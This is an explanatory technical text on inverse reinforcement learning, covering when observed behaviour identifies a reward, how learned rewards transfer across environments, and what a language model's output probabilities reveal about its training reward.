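An observer of a noisy agent learns the probability of every action, which is a real number, so the counting argument doesn't apply. In a single environment, the behaviour of a maximum causal entropy agent with known α determines R(s, a) up to potential shaping. A second discount factor can also remove this ambiguity, because shaping terms that cancel at one discount factor may not cancel at another.

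Earlier, shaping turned the original reward with c = 0 into one that gives 1 for switching in state 1, −2 for switching in state 2 and 0 for staying in either state. With α = 1, the two rewards produce the same policy at γ = 0.5 but different policies at γ = 0.25:

| Reward | Discount factor | Probability of staying in state 1 | Probability of leaving state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.206 |
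| Shaped | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.206 |
| Original | 0.25 | 0.459 | 0.238 |
| Shaped | 0.25 | 0.334 | 0.156 |

An optimal agent would switch in state 1 and stay in state 2 under both rewards at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so varying the discount factor would not distinguish the rewards. Two discount factors are enough to distinguish them if the agent is noisy.

Cao and colleagues work out when two conditions identify the reward. Let V₁ and V₂ be the agent's optimal values under the two conditions, including its bonus for randomness. The reward is the same in both, so subtracting one policy formula from the other eliminates it:

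α log π₁(a | s) − α log π₂(a | s) = γ₁ Σ τ₁(s' | s, a) V₁(s') − V₁(s) − γ₂ Σ τ₂(s' | s, a) V₂(s') + V₂(s)

Both sums run over s'. The observer knows everything on the left side, and the right side is linear in the unknown values. This gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns. Once the observer has solved for V₁, they can compute the reward from the policy formula.

The equations can't determine everything, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues' condition, which they call value-distinguishing, ensures that this is the only remaining freedom. It says that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

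w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ τ₁(s' | s, a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ τ₂(s' | s, a) w₂(s'), for every s and a

at least one of them must be constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term for one of the conditions, with its sign reversed. A change to the reward goes unnoticed only if it is potential shaping under both conditions at once, and the requirement is that every such change merely adds a constant.

In the two-state example with the same transitions and two discount factors, the equations for staying give (1 − γ₁) w₁(s) = (1 − γ₂) w₂(s) in each state. Substituting this into the equation for switching in state 1 gives

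(γ₁ − γ₂) · [ w₁(1) − w₁(2) ] = 0

If the discount factors differ, w₁ must be constant. Any two different discount factors therefore identify all four rewards up to a constant, even if the observer knew none of them beforehand. But if the discount factors are close, small errors in the estimated probabilities greatly affect the result. Halving the gap between the discount factors roughly doubles the error in the difference between the two state values.

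Cao and colleagues tested this with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards and transitions. They gave their algorithm the exact policy for γ = 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. It found rewards that reproduced the policy but differed from the true reward. After they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

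The observer can recover the scale of the reward because they know α. If they knew only that α was the same under both conditions, the scale would remain unknown, as it is in Amin and Singh's experiments.

### Testing whether the observations are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors always identify the reward up to a constant for a class of one-dimensional control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. In finite environments, two discount factors can fail to do so. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition when the transitions are the same under both discount factors. If P_a is the transition matrix for action a, and b is one fixed action, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the differences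 P_b − P_a for all other actions a has rank |S| − 1.

This means the agent must have some influence over every non-constant feature of the next state. A chess knight, for example, can't influence the colour of the square it lands on, because every move takes it to a square of the opposite colour. If it receives a bonus for each move from a white square, it gets the bonus on every other move whatever route it takes, so its behaviour can't reveal the bonus at any discount factor.

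Cao and colleagues' results on state-only rewards give a simple check for deterministic environments. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Two discount factors are enough exactly when chains of links connect all the states. In the two-state example, the agent can reach both states from state 1, so the condition holds. In the knight's case, the condition fails because the links never connect a white square to a black one.

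Different transition probabilities don't always solve the problem either. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant if part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Weather is a typical example. If the agent can't affect the rain, a bonus for every rainy day doesn't affect its choices, so an observer can't detect the bonus by watching more agents, even in environments with different weather patterns.

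For two environments in general, Rolland and colleagues replace Cao and colleagues' condition with an equivalent one that is easier to check. They build a matrix with one row of blocks for each action a:

[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ   I − γ₂P₂ₐ ]

I is the identity matrix, and P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the whole matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the two-state example with two discount factors, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, as required.

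The test extends to any number of agents with the same reward. With three agents, the matrix compares the first environment with each of the others, and its rank must be 3|S| − 1. Each additional environment adds |S| unknown values and |S||A| equations. If an environment provides no new information, its equations don't narrow the set of possible rewards.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition in 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was the required 35 in every pair. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares when they changed either the discount factor or the probability of a random move. So generic differences between environments are often enough. But the test fails when the environments have structural features such as exogenous variables.

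When the transition probabilities are estimates, small errors can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it really does. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true matrix passes the test provided that the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than

ε · √(2|A|) · max(γ₁, γ₂)

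For four actions and discount factors of 0.9, this singular value must be more than about 2.5 times the error.

Assumptions about the reward can make it identifiable even when the rank test fails. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes randomly. With 400 states and two environments, the rank was 552, below the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's output, its existing capital and its investment. The larger matrix for this version had rank 803, equal to the number of unknowns (800 state values and three weights), so the observer could recover the reward exactly, including the constant.

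Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for predicting behaviour in a new environment without identifying the whole reward. Every reward that fits the first two environments produces the right policy in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. In a windy grid, where the agent's actions do not affect the wind direction, they found that four experts, each facing different winds, provided all the information available. The reward remained ambiguous, but the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new wind distribution.

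A single environment leaves the reward ambiguous even when the state and action spaces aren't finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the earlier results, including a 2024 linear-algebraic analysis by Shehab and colleagues, to very general spaces, including continuous ones. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed transitions, a noisy expert still reveals the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events of zero probability.

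### Choosing which environment to watch next

Passing the rank test shows that enough data would identify the reward, but not how to collect the data efficiently. Buening and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select informative environments adaptively and combine the demonstrations from all of them. In their experiments, the learned rewards were more robust to changes in the transitions than those of several other methods. They do not guarantee how many demonstrations their approach needs.

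*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a maximum causal entropy expert with a known noise level. It assumes that tasks have a fixed length and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a finite list and sees a batch of demonstrations there. The learner aims to find a reward whose policy performs well in every environment on the list.

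The method measures how strongly the expert's policy in each environment would respond to a small change in the feature weights. If a change in some direction has no effect on the policy, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it, whereas a few may be enough if the effect is large. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to give the most information about the directions in which its estimate is still uncertain.

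The worst-case loss of return after n rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments, although the bound on the length of the first phase includes that number as a factor. Villin and colleagues call this bound conservative and found that a much shorter first phase worked well in their experiments. Their method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

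If the observer assumes the wrong noise level for the expert, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model. For environments outside the list, the loss falls at the same rate but may never reach zero, because behaviour in them can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

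## When the missing information matters

The full set of optimal actions is enough to program a machine for the same environment. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for this use under the test that Skalse and colleagues propose. But if the machine's policy isn't exactly optimal or the environment changes, the losses that the observer couldn't see will matter.

### Planners that fall short of the best policy

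Most planning algorithms stop at a policy that is nearly optimal. A policy's shortfall is the sum of the losses from its mistakes, weighted by how often it makes them. Let ℓ be the losses under the true reward and ℓ' those under a learned reward with the same optimal actions. If a policy falls short by ε under the learned reward, its shortfall under the true reward is at most

ε · the largest ratio ℓ(s, a) / ℓ'(s, a) over all suboptimal actions

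If ε is zero, nothing is lost. Otherwise, the ratio shows how much the ambiguity can magnify a small planning error. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward has c = −2 and the learned one has c = 0. Each stay in state 1 then loses 2.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the learned one, a ratio of 5. If a policy's expected discounted number of stays in state 1 is 0.2, it falls short by 0.1 under the learned reward but by 0.5 under the true one.

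If the rewards are swapped, the ratio is at most 1, so the true shortfall is no larger than the planner calculates. It is therefore safe for a planner that gets close to the best policy to overestimate how much reward a mistake loses.

The missing information matters when the best policy is unavailable. For the machine that must repeat a single action forever, learning c = −2 when the true value is 0 leads to choosing the wrong action, which lowers the return by 1. This loss is two thirds of the range of returns, which runs from 0 to 1.5 when c = 0.

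### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Skalse and Abate compare rewards using a STARC ("standardised reward comparison") distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. Comparing the numbers in two rewards directly would be misleading. Doubling a reward changes its numbers a lot without changing how it orders policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same numbers but order policies in opposite ways.

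The standard version has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping and successor redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. If the length is zero, all policies tie, and the reward stays at zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

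For the rewards with c = 0 and c = −2 and γ = 0.5, the first two steps give these numbers, with 0 for transitions that never happen:

| State and action | Smallest version, c = 0 | Smallest version, c = −2 | Scaled, c = 0 | Scaled, c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.24 | −0.77 |
| 1, switch | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.12 | 0.34 |
| 2, stay | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 2, switch | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.48 | −0.10 |

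The last two columns are 0.86 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.43. The angle between the two standardised rewards is about 51 degrees, and the STARC distance is the sine of half that angle.

The distance is useful because it limits how much someone can lose by trusting the wrong reward. Suppose policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the learned reward R₂. Skalse and Abate prove that replacing π₁ with π₂ can lower the true return J₁ by at most

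U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the distance, the bracket is the range of returns under the true reward, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant: for any two rewards, some pair of policies causes at least that much loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

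Skalse and Abate expect rewards with the same optimal policies to be far apart in many cases, but say the largest distance would be hard to calculate in general. In the two-state example, it approaches 0.78, between a compatible reward with c close to 0.5 and one with c far below zero. For a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent, the largest distance is 0, as long as the environment stays the same.

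### A different discount factor

Suppose the true reward has c = 0.3, the learned one has c = 0, and the observer watched the agent at γ = 0.5, where switching is optimal in state 1 under both rewards. At γ = 0.2, switching is still optimal under the learned reward. Under the true reward, however, switching is worth only 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. A machine planning with the learned reward therefore loses a third of the value available from state 1. At any discount factor above 0.5, switching would still be optimal under both rewards.

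The loss is modest because the example assumes the other three rewards are known. If they are unknown, shaping terms that cancel at the old discount factor can leave a large surplus at the new one.

In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent in state s₀ can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Suppose that, at γ = 0.9, shaping adds 900 to the reward for entering s₁ and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.89, the subtraction amounts to only 890 after discounting, so the detour gains 10. If the direct route was truly better by 1, the detour now appears better by 9.

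Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can make the missing information matter under all three standard models of behaviour, provided actions can affect the next state. For every observation, the compatible rewards include some whose STARC distance at the new discount factor is as close to 1 as one likes. A similar result holds for errors in the assumed discount factor.

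### A small change in the dynamics

Two similar theorems cover changes in transition probabilities. If successor redistribution leaves a model of behaviour unchanged, and the transition probabilities change even slightly in one state, then some compatible rewards have different optimal policies in the new environment. The distance between compatible rewards can again reach 1.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands one square to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares on the right, while another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Under both rewards, the squares on the left earn the exact opposite, and the squares directly above and below earn 0. Both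 rewards then average 1 for trying to move right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a grid where every move works as intended, an agent with the first reward moves right and an agent with the second moves left.

A smaller change can also matter. In the two-state example with c = 0, switching always works, so the observer learns nothing about M, the reward for trying to leave state 1 and failing. If M is actually 0 but the learned reward sets it to 1,000, then in an environment where switching out of state 1 fails 1% of the time, each attempt to switch seems to earn an extra 10 on average.

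| M in the learned reward | Best policy under the learned reward | Its true return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch in state 1, stay in state 2 | 1.50 |
| −1,000 | Always stay | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | Always switch | 0.00 |

With M = 1,000, a machine repeatedly leaves state 2 so that it can try to switch out of state 1. The rewards with M = 1,000 and M = −1,000 have a STARC distance of about 0.99 in the new environment, and larger values of M bring the distance closer to 1. In the original environment, the distance was 0, and even a noisy agent would have behaved identically under both rewards.

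### What the worst case assumes

This result depends on allowing rewards of any size. If the observer knew that every reward lay between −1 and 1, a 1% chance of failure could change the expected reward for switching by at most 0.01. That is too small to change the best policy in the example, where switching in state 1 is better than staying by about 0.5.

This problem also depends on rewards that vary with the successor state. If the reward is the same wherever an action leads, successor redistribution has nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate note that their theorems about new dynamics do not apply in that case, though a model of behaviour may still fail for other reasons.

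One such reason is potential shaping, which can have the same effect with state-action rewards. If Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2,000 in the original two-state environment, shaping adds 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 to the reward for switching in state 1. When the switch fails 1% of the time, only 990 of this cancels against later rewards, leaving a surplus of 10 per attempt. This surplus is the same as with M = 1,000, and it again makes the machine switch forever. So ruling out dependence on the successor state is not enough unless the size of the reward is also limited.

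Some assumptions rule out potential shaping. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are non-zero for only one transition. No two such rewards differ by shaping alone, so the theorems about discount factors don't apply to them.

### Guarantees for bounded rewards and noisy experts

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove positive results under more favourable conditions. They assume that the reward depends only on state and action and comes from a bounded set. They also assume that the expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, and visits every state with at least some minimum probability. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a new environment if the policy it produces there scores within ε of the best possible policy, measured by the expert's own reward plus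 the randomness bonus.

Their guarantees depend on an angle between environments. For given transition probabilities, the possible shaping terms form a linear subspace of the space of rewards, and a noisy expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to adding a term from this subspace. Changing the transition probabilities tilts the subspace, and the tilt is measured by principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes. Every such subspace contains the constant rewards, so at least one principal angle is always zero.

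With a single expert, the possible loss in a new environment has the bound

ε = (2 / η) · max{ 2ε̂ / σ, D² sin²θ }

Here ε̂ is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, D is the largest distance between two rewards in the allowed set, and θ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. The constants η and σ depend on the form of the randomness bonus, and σ also depends on the environment and the set of rewards. A small change in the transitions makes θ small, so a reward learned from one expert can safely transfer to nearby environments. The bound would be useless if D were unlimited, so the result does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems.

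To transfer the reward to every possible environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, the observer needs at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. The bound is then

ε = ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ₂ / 2) ]

where θ₂ is the second smallest principal angle between the two experts' environments. The rank test from earlier work only checks that θ₂ is not zero. In the two-state example, subtracting constants leaves one line from each subspace, so there is only one angle to calculate:

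| Second expert's environment | Angle θ₂ | Multiplier 1 / sin²(θ₂ / 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching out of state 1 fails 1% of the time | 0.14° | About 670,000 |
| Switching out of state 1 fails half the time | 8.2° | About 200 |
| The two actions in state 1 trade effects | 36.9° | 10 |

All three environments pass the rank test when combined with the original. But with a 1% failure rate, the bound multiplies any error in fitting the experts by about 670,000. The environment most similar to the original is the safest place to use a reward learned from one expert, though it adds the least information about that reward.

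Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an extreme example with two environments. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in one and a very small effect in the other. The exact opposite of the true reward then explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. Using that opposite reward leads to poor decisions in an environment where actions affect the next state more.

The researchers tested how the angle between two environments affects transfer in a windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle. The researchers then used the learned reward in a grid with a south wind, and in a grid without wind where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. The reward transferred better to both when the experts' winds were stronger.

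The guarantees weaken as the expert becomes less noisy. With the usual entropy bonus, the multiplier contains the factor

exp( 2R / [ (1 − γ)τ ] )

where R limits the size of each reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. For R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million, and it grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Another form of the bonus, based on Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential growth. These are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can improve. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for an expert with no randomness bonus, unless the observer makes further assumptions about the reward. So their results answer Skalse and Abate's worst case for noisy experts, but offer little to an observer of optimal actions.

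Experiments by Villin and colleagues show that the ambiguity also matters in randomly generated environments. They used sets of ten training environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 recordings:

| Method | Loss, evenly varied training set | Loss, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
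| Policy copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward learned in actively chosen environments | 0.029 | 0.126 |

The copied policy was not adjusted for the change of environment, yet it did better than planning with a reward learned from a single environment. Learning a reward transferred better than copying behaviour only when the recordings came from several environments, although it is often presented as the more transferable approach. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on the training set.

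### When other agents respond

If the observer's own actions affect the agent, a change in the observer's strategy also changes the agent's environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this in repeated games with a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a possibly random strategy, and the follower responds with the usual kind of noise. They count a learned reward as good enough if the strategy the leader derives from it works almost as well against the real follower as the best strategy would, even if the leader hasn't recovered the follower's exact reward.

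One of their applications is protecting wildlife from poachers. Suppose a ranger patrols either the north gate or the south gate of a park each day. A poacher knows the probability of each patrol but not where the ranger is that day, and decides whether to enter. Staying out is worth 0 to the poacher. Entering is worth −2 when the ranger is in the north and 2 when the ranger is in the south. If the ranger patrols each gate half the time, entering is worth 0 on average, so a noisy poacher enters half the time. Swapping the two values changes neither the average nor the poacher's behaviour.

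The ranger needs to know which case is true. With a noise level of 1, guarding the north gate every day reduces the chance of entry to 12% in the first case and raises it to 88% in the second. More data from the evenly split patrol can't show which case is true. Any other fixed patrol also reveals only one weighted average of the two values.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, this problem arises with every fixed strategy the leader could use while learning. However many responses the leader records, no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss below a certain positive amount. The leader therefore has to vary its strategy. The ranger, for example, would learn both values by guarding each gate for some time.

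Their algorithm chooses the leader's strategies to learn about the follower's reward, which they assume is a weighted sum of d known features. After K interactions, its loss is at most proportional to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that in some games no method can reduce the loss faster than 1/√K, so halving it takes roughly four times as many interactions.

Under the weaker goal, much of the reward can remain unknown without harm. For example, the poacher might gain something whenever the ranger is in the north, whether or not the poacher enters the park. Because this gain doesn't affect the poacher's choices, the ranger would learn nothing about it and would never need to.

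### Inferring the goals of a language model

An observer may also want to know what an AI system is trying to achieve. A reward that merely reproduces the system's behaviour isn't enough to establish this, just as it isn't enough to establish a person's motives.

A language model is in some ways an ideal subject. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The observer therefore knows the transitions exactly and can start the model in any state by writing a prompt. With access to the model's parameters, the observer can also calculate the probability of every token instead of estimating it from samples.

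But a language model that samples its tokens isn't an optimal agent in the sense used so far. It normally gives every token some probability, however small. If the observer treated all tokens with positive probability as optimal, they would have to conclude that all texts are equally good. If they treated only the most probable token as optimal, they would avoid this but discard the information in the other probabilities.

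The maximum causal entropy model fits the language model's probabilities perfectly, but the fit is no evidence that the language model has a goal, because the logarithm of any such policy is a reward that explains it. This is also true of a model trained without any reward, only to predict the next token in existing text. The reward recovered from that model describes which texts are likely and may give no information about what the model would pursue in a new situation.

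Reinforcement learning gives the question a clearer answer, because there is a known training reward to compare with. Developers often train a model to increase a reward r(x, y) for giving reply y to prompt x, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model, π the trained one and κ the weight on the penalty. If the penalty is the standard one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and training reaches the best possible policy, then

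r(x, y) = κ log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + b(x)

where b(x) is the same for all replies to a prompt. An observer who has both models and knows κ can recover the difference in reward between any two replies to the same prompt. If training stops early, the formula describes the change in the model's behaviour but not necessarily the reward.

Ignoring the starting model can reverse the inferred ranking of two replies. Suppose the starting model gives reply A with probability 0.9 and reply B with probability 0.1, and the training reward for B is higher by 1. With κ = 1, the trained model gives A with probability 0.77 and B with probability 0.23. An observer who assumes that the trained model maximises reward plus entropy infers that A is better by 1.2. An observer who compares the trained model with the starting model infers, correctly, that B is better by 1.

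Even this comparison can't determine b(x), because the model doesn't choose its prompts during training. If developers later let the model choose its next task and it maximises the same reward, differences in b(x) between tasks could affect which one it chooses, just as potential shaping matters when the transitions change.

Every compatible reward reproduces the model's replies, so checking that a recovered reward does so can't show whether it is the right one. A more demanding test is to use the reward to predict what the system will do when its available choices change. Researchers can also train a model on a known reward and see whether the method recovers it. To compare the two rewards, they need a measure such as the STARC distance, calculated in the environment where they intend to use the recovered reward.
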